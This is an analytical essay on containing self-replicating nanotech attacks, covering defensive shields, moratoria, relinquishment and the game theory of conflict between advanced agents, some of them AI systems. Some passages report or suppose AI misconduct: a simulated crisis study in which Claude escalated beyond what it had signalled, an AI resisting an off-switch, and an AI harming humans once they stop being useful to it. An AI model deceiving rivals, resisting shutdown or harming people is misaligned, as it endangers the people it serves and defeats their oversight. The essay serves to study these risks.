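Brad Templeton, who was involved with the Foresight Institute, argued in *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* (2005) that factories can produce defenders faster than defenders can copy themselves. A self-replicating defender has to carry tools and instructions for copying itself, which take time to build and do nothing to stop the enemy. In his example, a defender takes an hour to copy itself and spends half that time on the copying equipment, so one defender needs 30 hours to become a billion. A factory with a billion existing constructors can make a billion defenders without that equipment in half an hour.

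At that constant rate, the factory stays ahead for about 36 hours, until each side has produced some 70 billion machines. But the example compares a billion constructors with a single replicator. If the defender had stockpiled a billion replicators instead, those replicators would match the factory's output after two hours and then overtake it. Templeton's answer was a factory that could add constructors in an emergency. Its constructors would be simpler than free-living replicators, so they could multiply faster, while people kept control of the instructions.

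Factory-made defenders also have to travel. A defender flying 10 km at 10 metres a second takes 1,000 seconds to arrive. In that time, attackers with a τ of 1,000 seconds multiply 2.7-fold, but those with a τ of 100 seconds multiply 22,000-fold. Templeton expected the travel delay to be minor, which is reasonable for the slower replicators but badly wrong for the faster ones.

Replicating defenders avoid the journey and can start somewhat later than the attackers. If they begin with the same mass, multiply as fast and need only 1 per cent of the attackers' mass to defeat them, they can start up to 4.6τ later, which is 77 minutes when τ is 1,000 seconds. They would still need raw material, energy and time to fight, and time spent fighting would slow their growth.

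The hardest case for either approach is an attack that has already spread everywhere, as in Turchin's quiet first phase. Kurzweil calculated that if the replicators had used only one in a thousand trillion of the living world's carbon atoms by then, consuming the biosphere would take about 50 doublings of 100 seconds each, or roughly 90 minutes. He left out waste heat, which would make the last part much slower. But the attackers would double 18 times, growing 260,000-fold, in the half-hour that Templeton's factory needs to make its first batch.

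Only defenders already in place could respond in time. Eugene Leitl argued in reply to Bradbury that sensors, stores of defenders and the means to deploy them would have to cover the whole landscape. This network might not need self-replicating machines. A few tens of milligrams of stockpiled defenders per square metre might be enough, if they could recognise the attackers and reach them within seconds.

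Replication would help defenders most when they needed to replace losses in a long fight or had underestimated the attack. It would also create a new danger, because a shield that spread through the environment by copying itself would look much like the start of an attack.

### What immune systems show

Drexler's main evidence that a shield could work was that living things already hold off replicators. Bacteria often get into the blood during dental work or surgery, and *Microbivores*, Freitas's paper on a design for an artificial white blood cell, notes that white blood cells and fixed cells in the spleen, liver and lungs normally remove them. So defenders can usually find and destroy replicators inside a crowded body without destroying the body.

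The immune system uses both defenders that multiply and defenders that don't, so it doesn't settle the argument between Freitas and Kurzweil. The bone marrow produces white blood cells called neutrophils, which circulate ready to fight and don't divide. Other white cells, called lymphocytes, multiply after they recognise a particular invader, but they can take days to reach useful numbers. The body needs neutrophils to contain an infection while the lymphocytes multiply.

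Protection on this scale requires substantial resources. In the same 1997 discussion as Bostrom, the researcher Anders Sandberg pointed out that immune systems use a lot of energy, and that animals had evolved sex, with its own complications and drawbacks, partly to improve their chances against parasites. He concluded that active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

Bostrom replied that evolved parasites might be a poor guide to designed ones, because an engineer can study a defence and build something to defeat it without waiting for a useful mutation. He thought this advantage might disappear if engineers designed the defence too. He also asked whether complex organisms would remain viable if attackers used chemical reactions that life had never encountered. Immune systems offer no evidence on that question, because they have only faced attackers made from the same materials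 as themselves.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses, which people design, as a more recent precedent. He argued that antivirus software had developed one threat at a time, without a grand plan, and had kept the viruses mostly a nuisance. Turchin thought computers were much easier to defend than the physical world, because their owners can switch them off, start them from a clean disk and receive new antivirus software almost instantly, and because many people tolerate some infection.

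## Could a shield be trusted with the power it needs?

A shield able to stop a fast attack might consist of millions of tonnes of machines that cover nearly all the land on Earth and destroy within seconds whatever they identify as hostile. If it mistook something harmless for a replicator, or if the wrong people gained control of it, it could do as much damage as a replicator attack.

Splitting control among rivals who watch one another would make the whole shield much harder to seize, but it would also make parts of the shield more likely to fight each other. Safer designs and bans avoid these dangers, but they mainly prevent accidents, and a capable state could get around nearly all of them.

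### Joy's objection

Joy warned in his *Wired* essay that a shield might attack the biosphere, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. Later in 2000, replying to Freitas, he called such a shield "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. Freitas and Merkle quoted this remark and replied that attempts to block the research would fail, so the weapons would arrive with nothing ready to stop them.

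This is a good argument for having some defence, but it doesn't show that the defence would be safe. A shield with a 1 per cent chance each year of wrecking the biosphere would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a century. Such a shield would be worth having only if the risk without it were higher, and nobody has a sound estimate of either risk.

In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil replied to Joy's objection that people are better off with an immune system even though it can turn on them. That is true because people encounter dangerous microbes every day. Nobody can yet build a replicator that could consume the biosphere, so a shield deployed now would add a danger without removing one. Kurzweil's comparison becomes stronger once such replicators exist.

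### NanoShield

In 2006 Freitas and the futurist Michael Vassar drafted a plan for a global shield, called NanoShield, for the Lifeboat Foundation. Freitas later explained that it was partly a response to Drexler's warning and to his own study of ecophagy. In 2008 a spokesperson for the foundation gave some idea of the plan's scale by saying that it wouldn't be funding "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms" in the near future. Utility fog is a proposed swarm of tiny robots that link arms to form solid objects.

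The Lifeboat Foundation doesn't treat its NanoShield plan as a guarantee. It also proposes bunkers in case the shield fails, and it gave its 2006 award jointly to Freitas and Joy.

Turchin's critique for the Lifeboat Foundation gives the fullest account of the shield proposal's assumptions about trust. According to Turchin, Vassar and Freitas expected overlapping layers of protection to make the shield completely safe from hackers, and they expected defenders to outnumber attackers by many orders of magnitude. He thought computer security suggested the opposite, since virus writers far outnumber antivirus projects and hackers have broken into all the major software systems.

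He suggested an even more drastic defence: turning all the matter on Earth into microscopic robots in advance. Everything would look the same, but every object would consist of tiny units with their own immune defences, much as a body consists of cells. He conceded that harmful instructions could still spread through such a world like a computer virus.

### Attacks on harmless targets

Isolated mistakes would hardly matter. If monitors raised 10,000 false alarms a second and the shield destroyed a living cell each time, it would destroy about 3 × 10¹¹ cells a year, roughly 1 per cent of the cells in one human body.

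A systematic mistake would be far worse, because the shield would attack every organism that matched its faulty description of an enemy. Monitors that visited each cell once a year would take months to kill most of a harmless species, which would give people time to notice. But to suppress a replicator with a replication time τ of 1,000 seconds, the shield has to find each copy within about that time. Wherever it was dense enough to do that, it would destroy about 97 per cent of a harmless species in an hour.

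Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, therefore wanted research on ways to distinguish friend from foe. As another safeguard, the shield could check each target before acting, but the replicators would keep multiplying during the check. The table shows how much they would multiply if no resources ran short.

| Replication time τ | 1-minute check | 10-minute check | 1-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
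| 100 seconds | 1.8-fold | 400-fold | 4 quadrillion-fold |
| 1,000 seconds | 1.06-fold | 1.8-fold | 37-fold |
| 10,000 seconds | 1.01-fold | 1.06-fold | 1.4-fold |

Waiting a minute for an automatic check does little harm in any case, but only slow replicators leave people time to deliberate. As a compromise, the shield could act immediately within a small area and need human approval for anything larger. If it had a faulty description of its target, it would then destroy a patch of forest instead of a species. This would work well for an accident that started in one place, but an attack that began everywhere at once would require people to approve the response in every area simultaneously.

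Automation also removes a safeguard of ordinary armies, whose soldiers can refuse an order they think is criminal. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* warns that machines with some built-in resistance to corrupt orders would take longer to develop, so governments are likely to deploy machines without it.

### One wrong command

Turchin argued that every system has a control centre, which is its weak point, and that a single erroneous command to NanoShield could destroy the world. An AI in charge of the shield might also malfunction. He thought adding more control systems wouldn't necessarily help, because a more complex system behaves less predictably.

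The size of the defence suggests that he wasn't exaggerating. The 5.2 million tonnes of defenders needed to hold back heat-limited replicators comes to about 600 grams for every person alive. Freitas estimates that a milligram of hostile machines would take 60 years to kill someone by drilling through tissue, so at that rate 600 grams would take less than an hour.

The people who run the shield could misuse it. Turchin pointed out that the case for NanoShield rests on the fear that a few people in a large population will want to destroy the world, but people would run the shield too. Suppose one person in a million would misuse the shield, and any of its thousand operators could do so alone. The chance that the staff includes such a person is then 0.1 per cent. If misuse took two operators, the chance of having at least two such people on the staff would be only about one in two million.

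However, the job itself could worsen these odds. The Foresight Institute argues that great power attracts people who want to abuse it, and that honest officials can become targets for extortion. If would-be abusers were a hundred times more common among the operators than in the general population, the two chances would rise to about 10 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

Outsiders could subvert a shield in several ways. Turchin imagined terrorists who pose as defenders and offer a protective system with a hidden feature that lets them reprogram it. He also described a computer virus that takes over a factory and makes it produce hostile machines, which then connect to the shield's network and attack it from within.

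Peterson and colleagues think any shield would first need trustworthy software. Their best example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved mathematically that it is secure. It also withstood a full-scale simulated attack. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers described, and it covers much less software than a planetary defence would need. Peterson and colleagues also doubt that such methods will spread quickly, because people tend to respond to a major breach by spending more on familiar methods that have already failed.

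### Would a global shield need a world government?

Because NanoShield would have to cover the whole Earth and would also be an effective weapon against people, Turchin thought it should come only after the "full and final political unification of the globe". That unification would follow either a world war or a catastrophe terrible enough to make humanity unite, so on this view the shield would probably come only after a disaster.

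Worldwide coverage doesn't always require a single government. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

But vaccinators carried no weapons that could overthrow the governments that admitted them. Countries might well share sensors on the same terms as vaccines, yet refuse to let a foreign government place destructive machines in their soil. Turchin's argument is therefore much more convincing for the shield's destructive machines than for its sensors.

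Giving up the shield wouldn't avoid the problem. Beliefnet's *bill joy killjoy* (2000) observed that Joy's proposal to limit the pursuit of dangerous knowledge also implies some form of world governance, because a ban in only some countries leaves the others free to continue.

### A shield whose parts distrust one another

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann want worldwide protection without a single ruler. In their design, many parties each run part of the shield, and every part monitors the others as well as the outside world. If one part breaks the rules, the others work together to disable it. The Foresight Institute calls this a "mutually suspicious" system and compares it to a defence pact whose members unite against any member that misbehaves.

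Peterson and colleagues chose their automatic monitoring network, which reports to people only when agreed triggers occur, after considering two alternatives. Top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse. Letting everyone watch everyone else would make abuse harder to hide but would destroy privacy.

A sniffer dog works much like the network, since it reacts to explosives in a bag and reveals nothing else about the contents. Cryptography can similarly limit what a system reveals about data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer analyse data without decrypting it, and some face-recognition systems already use it to report only whether an image shows a particular suspect. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more, might let the network prove that it had followed the agreed criteria.

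Leaks are harder to police than violence because the other parts of the shield can detect one part attacking somebody, but not secretly copying somebody's data. The Foresight Institute acknowledges that a system designed to hide information is also hard to check for leaks. Cryptography also can't guarantee that the sensors report accurate data.

Peterson and colleagues propose publishing the shield's design and letting anyone test it in simulation, long before anyone could build it. They would also state publicly that all parties must deploy it at the same time. According to the Foresight Institute, the United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology when it offered other nuclear powers its inventions for preventing unauthorised launches.

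Open design helps rivals trust the shield, but it also helps attackers. Anyone who knows exactly what the monitors look for can test disguises until one works. The parties could publish the rules for using force and keep the recognition methods secret, but then no country could be sure the secret list of targets didn't include its own defences. The parties might let a small group of inspectors from every side see the list, but that would bring back the problem of insiders.

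### Would the parts fight each other?

Suppose nine parties run equal shares of the shield, and each share has an independent 5 per cent chance of being captured over a decade. The chance that a majority are captured is about one in 30,000, compared with 5 per cent for a shield with one operator. But there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one share is captured, and the others would then have to disable it by force.

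Mutual suspicion thus replaces a small chance of total capture with a much larger chance of internal fighting. This is worthwhile if the fighting stays small. In a standard model of combat, where each side loses machines at a rate proportional to the number of enemy machines, eight shares fighting one lose less than 1 per cent of their strength. If the shield splits five against four, the winners are left with three shares, a third of the original shield.

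An attacker could try to cause such a split without capturing anything, for example by faking evidence that some parts had broken the rules. The remaining defenders would be much weaker when the replicators arrived. Turchin noted that antivirus programs already have a mild form of this problem, since most block one another and can't run on the same computer.

The shares' independence matters even more than their number. If all nine ran the same software, and it had a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that let somebody seize every share at once, the chance of total capture would be about 300 times the calculated figure. The parties could each write their own version, but the versions would then be more likely to differ in what they classify as an attack.

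The shares would also have to overlap geographically. If each country ran the only machines on its own territory, a government planning an attack would control the machines meant to stop it. Each country would therefore have to allow machines controlled by its rivals onto its territory, which is probably the hardest condition to negotiate.

The Foresight Institute compares the design to a blockchain, a shared digital record whose many keepers check one another, so nobody has to trust any single one. The comparison works for agreeing on rules and recording who did what, but less well for enforcement, because people can reject a false entry but can't undo the destruction of a forest.

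Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that their design would still concentrate power, giving the completed system an effective monopoly of force. The Foresight Institute admits to a "great fear" that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover. It argues for trying anyway because otherwise somebody may build a shield with no internal controls at all.

An American surveillance programme shows why that worry is reasonable. William Binney, then a senior official at the National Security Agency, developed a system called ThinThread that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. A power able to build a shield with such safeguards might likewise prefer to build one without them.

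### Designs that can't run wild

Preventive measures would make it unnecessary to station weapons everywhere. Freitas called a replicator "inherently safe" if it can't survive mutation, can't evolve, and doesn't compete with living things or feed on them. He proposed combining the broadcast architecture, in which machines receive their instructions from outside, with the vitamin architecture, in which they need an essential ingredient supplied to them, so that an escaped machine would lack both.

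These precautions should work very well against accidents, and they would also hinder a thief who stole a machine without its transmitter or special ingredient. But they wouldn't stop a capable attacker, who could supply both or do without them. Turchin added that machines and factories can each build the other, so a device that wasn't designed to replicate might still be able to make one that was.

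Broadcast control could make the shield safer, because defenders that needed a constant signal would stop when the operators switched it off. But an attacker could also stop them by jamming the signal just before releasing replicators. Jamming would be harder if any one of several transmitters could keep the defenders running, but the defenders would then be harder to stop if someone hostile took control of one transmitter.

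### Freitas's moratorium

In 2000, Freitas recommended an international moratorium on all experiments with self-foraging replicators made from non-biological hardware. He later compared the approach to how governments treat explosives, where anyone can buy a highway flare but treaties and inspections restrict nuclear weapons to a few states.

A narrow ban would be easier to enforce than general regulation. If every free-living artificial replicator were illegal, inspectors who found one wouldn't have to check whether its owner had a licence. The ban would also leave factories free to make medicines and other goods, so fewer people would have a reason to break it.

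Freitas's proposed moratorium has two large gaps. He excluded biological organisms because he considered existing American guidelines on genetic research sufficient, so the moratorium wouldn't cover mirror bacteria, which now look like the more realistic danger. He also excluded software simulations, which he called essential preparatory work. A state could therefore legally complete much of a weapon's design and do only the construction in secret.

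Freitas recognised that some criminals and rogue states would ignore a moratorium. He proposed better monitoring and defences already in position to counter them, so the moratorium still depends on a shield in these cases.

### Giving up the technology

Joy's relinquishment would go further and stop the research that leads to such weapons. The arms-control writer Sean Howard drafted an "inner space" treaty modelled on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, and a fallback version that would outlaw all nanoscale research and development. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* objected that the fallback, if anyone could enforce it, would halt essentially all scientific and technological progress.

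Even a narrower treaty would be hard to enforce. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* predicts that the technology would let people make weapons quickly and cheaply with a very small manufacturing base. Inspectors might need surveillance as intrusive as the shield's to find such a small base.

Freitas and Merkle cite the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who recalled that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that German missiles later bombarded London instead of the other way round. The story shows that one country's ban doesn't restrain others, but it is weak evidence against an international ban, because the British law didn't stop the government from developing rockets and the missiles fell nearly seventy years after it passed.

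A better precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans a class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. A determined state could also sign a ban on molecular manufacturing and secretly break it.

Relinquishment could still delay such a state. Only a few laboratories can now build structures by positioning atoms, and a secret programme would lose the open research, suppliers and trained staff it could otherwise use. Freitas and Merkle are right that no ban is likely to stop every group for ever, but a delay of ten or twenty years would be valuable if people used it to prepare defences. Joy seemed to move towards this view in 2003, when he told *Wired* that "the good guys" needed a head start.

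## If negotiations between advanced agents fail, could a replicator attack be contained?

If talks between two powerful agents broke down and one released replicators, a shield could probably contain the attack if it was already in place and could recognise the replicators. The agents might be states, alliances or AI systems acting for themselves. Without a shield, nothing would stop a fast attack once it had begun, so safety would depend on deterring it.

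Shields also affect whether negotiations fail. They can make peace easier by reducing the reward for striking first, but if only one side is building a shield, the other has a reason to attack before it is finished.

### Why talks fail when a deal exists

War destroys things that both sides value, so some agreement would always leave both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, gives two main reasons why rational leaders fight anyway. Either the two sides have private information that they can't credibly share, or they can't trust each other to keep a deal.

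Suppose that two agents are dividing something worth 100 and that each would lose 30 by going to war, whoever wins. An agent that expects to win with probability p expects 100p − 30 from fighting. If the agents agree about the odds, some division leaves both better off than fighting. They can both prefer war only if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 160 per cent, for example if each is 85 per cent sure of winning.

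Sharing information would remove such a disagreement, but each side can gain by exaggerating its strength or hiding it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by explaining its plan, because revealing the plan would have made it less likely to work. An agent with replicators would face the same difficulty. It could prove that they worked by handing over a sample, but the rival could then use the sample to make its monitors recognise them.

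Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent negotiations from failing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes these failures to strategic incentives, not a lack of ability, and concludes that progress in AI may not solve them by default. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises played by AI models that are no longer the most advanced. Claude did what it had signalled 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. The models had nothing real to lose, but the pattern shows how an agent's honesty over small matters could mislead a rival about large ones.

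Trust becomes a problem when power is shifting. Suppose two agents are evenly matched today, so each expects 20 from fighting, but one will soon have a 95 per cent chance of winning. The declining agent would then expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so it would have to accept almost any offer. Its rival can promise it a share of 30 for ever, but will have no reason to keep that promise later. The declining agent may therefore do better to attack now, even if both sides understand each other perfectly. Fearon stresses that its motive is fear of the peace it would later have to accept, rather than fear of invasion.

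Powell (2006) traced preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over strategic territory all to large, rapid shifts in power. Self-copying industry could cause such shifts, and so could the terms of a settlement. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that an AI system would lose power by accepting an off-switch. An agent that gave up its replicators would also lose power. One solution, Fearon suggests, is for the rising side to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength before it becomes dominant.

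### What a first strike is worth

A first-strike advantage can rule out a deal even when neither side is growing faster than the other. Suppose two agents are dividing resources worth 100, an attacker loses 30 by fighting, and whoever strikes first wins everything with probability 0.9. Each agent then expects 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60 from striking first. Each will keep the peace only if it receives at least 60, but there is only 100 to divide between them.

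If a shield cuts the first striker's chance of success to 0.6, each agent expects 30 from striking, and any division that gives both at least 30 can last. The threshold in this example is a 0.8 chance, at which each expects 50 from striking. A shield can therefore prevent a war without being close to perfect.

The table shows what one agent can expect if the alternative to war is an even split.

| Outcome for one agent | First striker wins 90% | First striker wins 60% |
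|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 50 | 50 |
| It strikes first | 60 | 30 |
| Both strike at once | 20 | 20 |
| The other strikes first | −20 | 10 |

When the first striker wins 90 per cent of the time, attacking is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't build trust between them, because the one who is betrayed may not survive to retaliate.

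At 60 per cent, an agent does best to keep the peace if it expects peace and to strike if it expects an attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes relations between people and a powerful AI as this kind of game, with one peaceful outcome and one in which both sides attack. Fearon thought a small number of states should easily resolve such a problem by communicating, since none gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. In this example, talks can solve the problem only if the shield is good enough.

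Fearon thought that first-strike advantages usually just leave fewer workable deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle. He doubted that they often rule out every deal. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed that attacking first was a great advantage, yet they had already lived at peace with the same weapons. This precedent is less reassuring about replicators, because nobody has lived at peace with them yet.

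### Would anyone choose replicators?

Ecophagy is a poor way to win a war because it destroys the prize. In the example with a 90 per cent chance of victory, a first strike would be worth less than an even split if the weapon ruined more than about 11 per cent of the prize.

The replicators might reach the attacker's own territory. Waste heat would slow a worldwide attack, and wind could carry replicators beyond the target area in a regional one. An attacker could limit the number of copies or make the machines depend on a transmitter, but the defender might then be able to wait them out or jam the signal.

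In his late-1990s paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud dismissed germ weapons that replicate freely. He thought they would endanger their makers, probably be easy to defend against, and be useless against an enemy that didn't need people to run its war machine. He worried much more about self-copying factories that could make ordinary weapons in enormous numbers. An attacker could also aim the destroy phase of a replicator attack at power stations or weapons. Either approach would leave more for the attacker to capture than consuming the biosphere would.

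Rivals might even fight a war but agree not to use replicators. Goldstein, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that limited wars depend on conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect, such as the one between nuclear and conventional weapons. The release of a free-living replicator could be another such line. But Goldstein warns that people and AI systems may share few of these lines, because AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory.

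An agent might still build replicators for retaliation. If a first strike is worth 60 and an even split is worth 50, a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that lowers the attacker's payoff by 100 makes the strike worth no more than the split. But the threat works only if the rival knows about it and believes it. A device that releases replicators automatically would make the threat more believable than one that waits for an order, but it would also be more likely to go off by mistake.

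The other likely user is an agent that doesn't value the biosphere. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that makes the air unbreathable once it no longer needs human labour. This would do the system little harm, so it would have less need to defend against its own weapon. Replicators would be somewhat riskier for such a system, because machines that can digest all living matter might also digest the plastics and insulation in its factories.

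### Do replicating arsenals make equals unstable?

Gubrud argued that self-copying factories would end the stalemate produced by nuclear weapons. He suggested that the factories might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes, so a country that started one generation late would face an opponent with twice its forces. An advantage of a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed. A weaker country would therefore be tempted to build in secret and attack before it lost its lead, and a stronger country that noticed the build-up would be tempted to attack first.

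He expected the greatest danger in places that both sides occupied, such as the oceans and space. If the number of machines in a volume of sea grows a thousandfold, the average distance between neighbours falls to a tenth. The attacker can order all its machines to strike at the same time, while the victim's machines need time to detect the attack and pass on a warning. As the two forces become denser, the attacker can destroy more of the victim's machines before they respond.

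Energy would limit the race more than Gubrud's argument allows. Suppose that two rivals each control a tenth of the energy the world now uses and need 100 megajoules to build a kilogram of machines. Starting with one tonne of machines that double every fifteen minutes, each would reach its energy limit in under four hours, at about 26,000 tonnes. After that, each could add only about 70,000 tonnes an hour. A rival that started an hour late would have a sixteenth as many machines as the leader while both were growing exponentially. After three days, the leader would have built 5 million tonnes and the rival would be only about 1.4 per cent behind.

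The instability would therefore be worst in the first few hours. It would last longer if the machines needed less energy, or if one side could expand its power supply much faster than the other. With today's production methods, doubling would take about a year, so starting a few days late would hardly matter.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology often gives attackers a lasting advantage. He points out that the share of people killed in wars shows almost no long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, despite the change from swords to aircraft. Cheaper computers haven't let hackers take over the internet either. He tentatively attributes this to every attacker also being a defender, since an invader has to hold what it conquers and a hacker has to keep its own systems secure.

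Investment can similarly dampen a shift, because the more a new weapon threatens, the more its potential victims will pay for a countermeasure. If replicators threatened the whole biosphere, almost any effective shield would be worth its cost. But money can't help if the attack comes before anyone has designed the shield.

War deaths are also a weak measure of the balance between attack and defence. Ben Stewart, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, cited castles, cannon, machine guns and tanks as technologies that plainly favoured one side or the other for a time. According to the 2024 reply, a temporary advantage is enough for an attacker that permanently removes its victim. Another commenter, Wei Dai, observed that someone who wants to destroy the world with a bioweapon isn't also a defender, so Tabarrok's explanation doesn't cover the case people fear most.

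Whether extra spending by both sides helps the defender may depend on how much they already spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied simple models of land invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, increased investment by the two sides favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high.

Disguised replicators could follow the same pattern. Suppose the attacker and the defender each test a fraction f of all possible disguises, chosen independently. The attacker finds a share f(1 − f) that the defender has missed. This share rises from about 1 per cent when f is 1 per cent to 25 per cent when f is a half, then falls back to about 1 per cent when f is 99 per cent. But the attacker needs only one disguise that the defender has missed, and if there are a million possibilities, the attacker still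 finds about 9,900 when both sides test 99 per cent of them.

### Is one good weapon enough?

A forum essay, *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, makes the same point about weapons in general. The attacker chooses the weapon, so the defender must be ready for all of them. A single technology that favours attack could decide the war if it is cheap or easy to hide. If replicators turn out to favour defence, a clever attacker will use another weapon.

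The essay's footnotes give evidence on the other side. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine but still failed to conquer it. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost. The essay suggests that such examples may be weak evidence about wars of annihilation, because most attackers want to take something from their victims and so have to avoid destroying it.

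A successful attack with one weapon decides a war only if the victim can't recover or retaliate. A fast, undetected replicator attack might meet that condition, but a replicator that ate only asphalt would not. Likewise, a shield against replicators makes peace easier only if it lowers the attacker's overall chance of winning. If the attacker could switch to another weapon and still win 90 per cent of the time, the shield would prevent ecophagy but not the war.

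### Why a rival's shield can look like preparation for attack

The bargaining example also shows why a purely defensive project can alarm a rival. If only agent A has a shield, A still wins 90 per cent of the time when it strikes first, but B's chance of winning with a first strike falls to 60 per cent.

| Who has a shield | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Deals that both will keep |
|---|---|---|---|
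| Neither | 60 | 60 | None |
| Only A | 60 | 30 | A gets 60 to 70 |
| Both | 30 | 30 | A gets 30 to 70 |

Once A's shield works, peace is possible, but B can get at most 40. B can expect 60 from striking while A is still building, so it has a reason to attack even if A wants only to defend itself. Building both shields at the same time would remove this incentive, which supports Peterson and colleagues' plan for simultaneous deployment.

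A rival would also struggle to check what the shield's builder was making. Machines that can find and destroy hostile replicators could probably destroy the rival's weapons, and the factories that make these machines could make replicators too. Gubrud thought even shelters would alarm rivals, because self-copying machines might dig enough deep shelters for an entire population within days, which could make a nuclear war seem winnable.

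Missile defence seems to have caused this kind of reaction already. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon writes that America's missile defence and its withdrawal from the treaty restricting such defences appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists a missile defence that removes a rival's ability to strike back as a possible "defensive superweapon".

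In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) return to Drexler's idea of a shield that protects without threatening. Their version uses weapons with built-in constraints that would let them fire only in response to an attack. They cite the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons as a partial precedent, but note that these locks restrain individuals, not the military as a whole.

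A shield that obeyed such a rule could still help its owner attack. Agent A could strike agent B first with other weapons, and A's shield could then destroy B's retaliation, because the rule would count it as an attack. The rule would reassure B only if it covered all of A's important weapons, or if B kept some way to retaliate that the shield couldn't block.

### Equal rivals with shields in place

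If both sides have working shields, the outcome depends mainly on whether the defenders recognise the attacking replicators. Waste heat would limit how fast the attackers could multiply, so a modest stock of defenders could hold back any they recognised. The number of defenders would hardly matter if the attackers used a disguise that the monitors had never seen.

An attacker would therefore probably strike the shield before releasing replicators, or at the same moment. Suppose the two sides have equal numbers of defensive machines and losses follow the standard combat model. If a surprise attack destroys a fifth of the victim's machines before they respond, the attacker can destroy the rest and keep 60 per cent of its own.

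Keeping the shields apart would reduce this danger. Fearon expects AI to favour defence in conventional war because attackers have to cross open ground, which exposes them to better sensors and weapons. The same should be true of machines that cross a border to reach an enemy's shield. But a shared shield would mix machines from rival states on the same territory so that they could watch one another, the arrangement Gubrud considered most vulnerable to surprise. A shared shield would be safer if no party controlled enough machines to defeat the others, even by striking first.

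Equal rivals with separate shields that can recognise most replicators therefore have the best chance of containing an attack and the least reason to start one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* concludes that states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because they then need few arms to deter an attack.

### Equal rivals without shields

If neither side has a shield, the result depends on whether the defender can build one faster than the replicators multiply. A defender that already had the design, the factories and a tenth of the world's energy would still need about three days to make the 5.2 million tonnes of machines that could hold back heat-limited replicators.

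One kilogram of replicators with a replication time τ of 1,000 seconds would reach the 4°C heat limit in about seven hours if they spread widely enough to keep finding food. By then, the defender would have produced only about a tenth of its machines. If τ were one day, the replicators would need about 29 days, which might leave time to detect the attack, build defensive machines and deploy them.

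In the faster case, the heat limit would give defenders about a month, unless the replicators stopped multiplying early to do selective damage. Defenders could still protect some places in that time, though the replicators would already have spread around the world.

Equal rivals without shields would have to rely on deterrence against fast replicators. Nuclear weapons could deter an attack if they would survive it and the victim could identify the attacker. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller warns that many covert attacks would be hard to attribute, which weakens the threat of punishment. Replicators could make attribution even harder, because an attacker could release them far from its own territory and they might show no sign of who made them. Deterrence would also fail against an agent that wasn't afraid of losing anything.

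### An attacker with a long lead

An attacker with a long industrial lead can overwhelm even a good shield. Under favourable conditions, defenders can hold back replicators with a hundred times their own mass, but an attacker whose industry has doubled seven more times than its rival's can exceed that ratio. The attacker could also test far more disguises for its replicators. It would have little reason to consume the biosphere, since it could probably win with more selective weapons.

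The weaker side's best protection is then its ability to retaliate. Fearon argues in his 2025 chapter that even a vast economic lead wouldn't let a state safely invade a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. A disarming attack would need thousands of uncertain steps to all succeed, and the attacker could never rehearse it in full. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of disabling each of 200 warheads would have only a 13 per cent chance of disabling them all.

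That calculation treats each failure as independent. If one method worked on every warhead, the chance of complete success could be much higher. Gubrud imagined sabotage machines as small as tiny insects that could get inside a rival's weapons and disable them all at a set time. He thought a country with a large enough lead might disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties, but he considered such a lead unlikely because the others would be racing to catch up.

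Rivals might act before it was clear whether a replicator attack could be contained. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage against any AI project that could give one country complete dominance. Fear of such dominance could also prompt attacks on a self-copying industrial base while it was still small.

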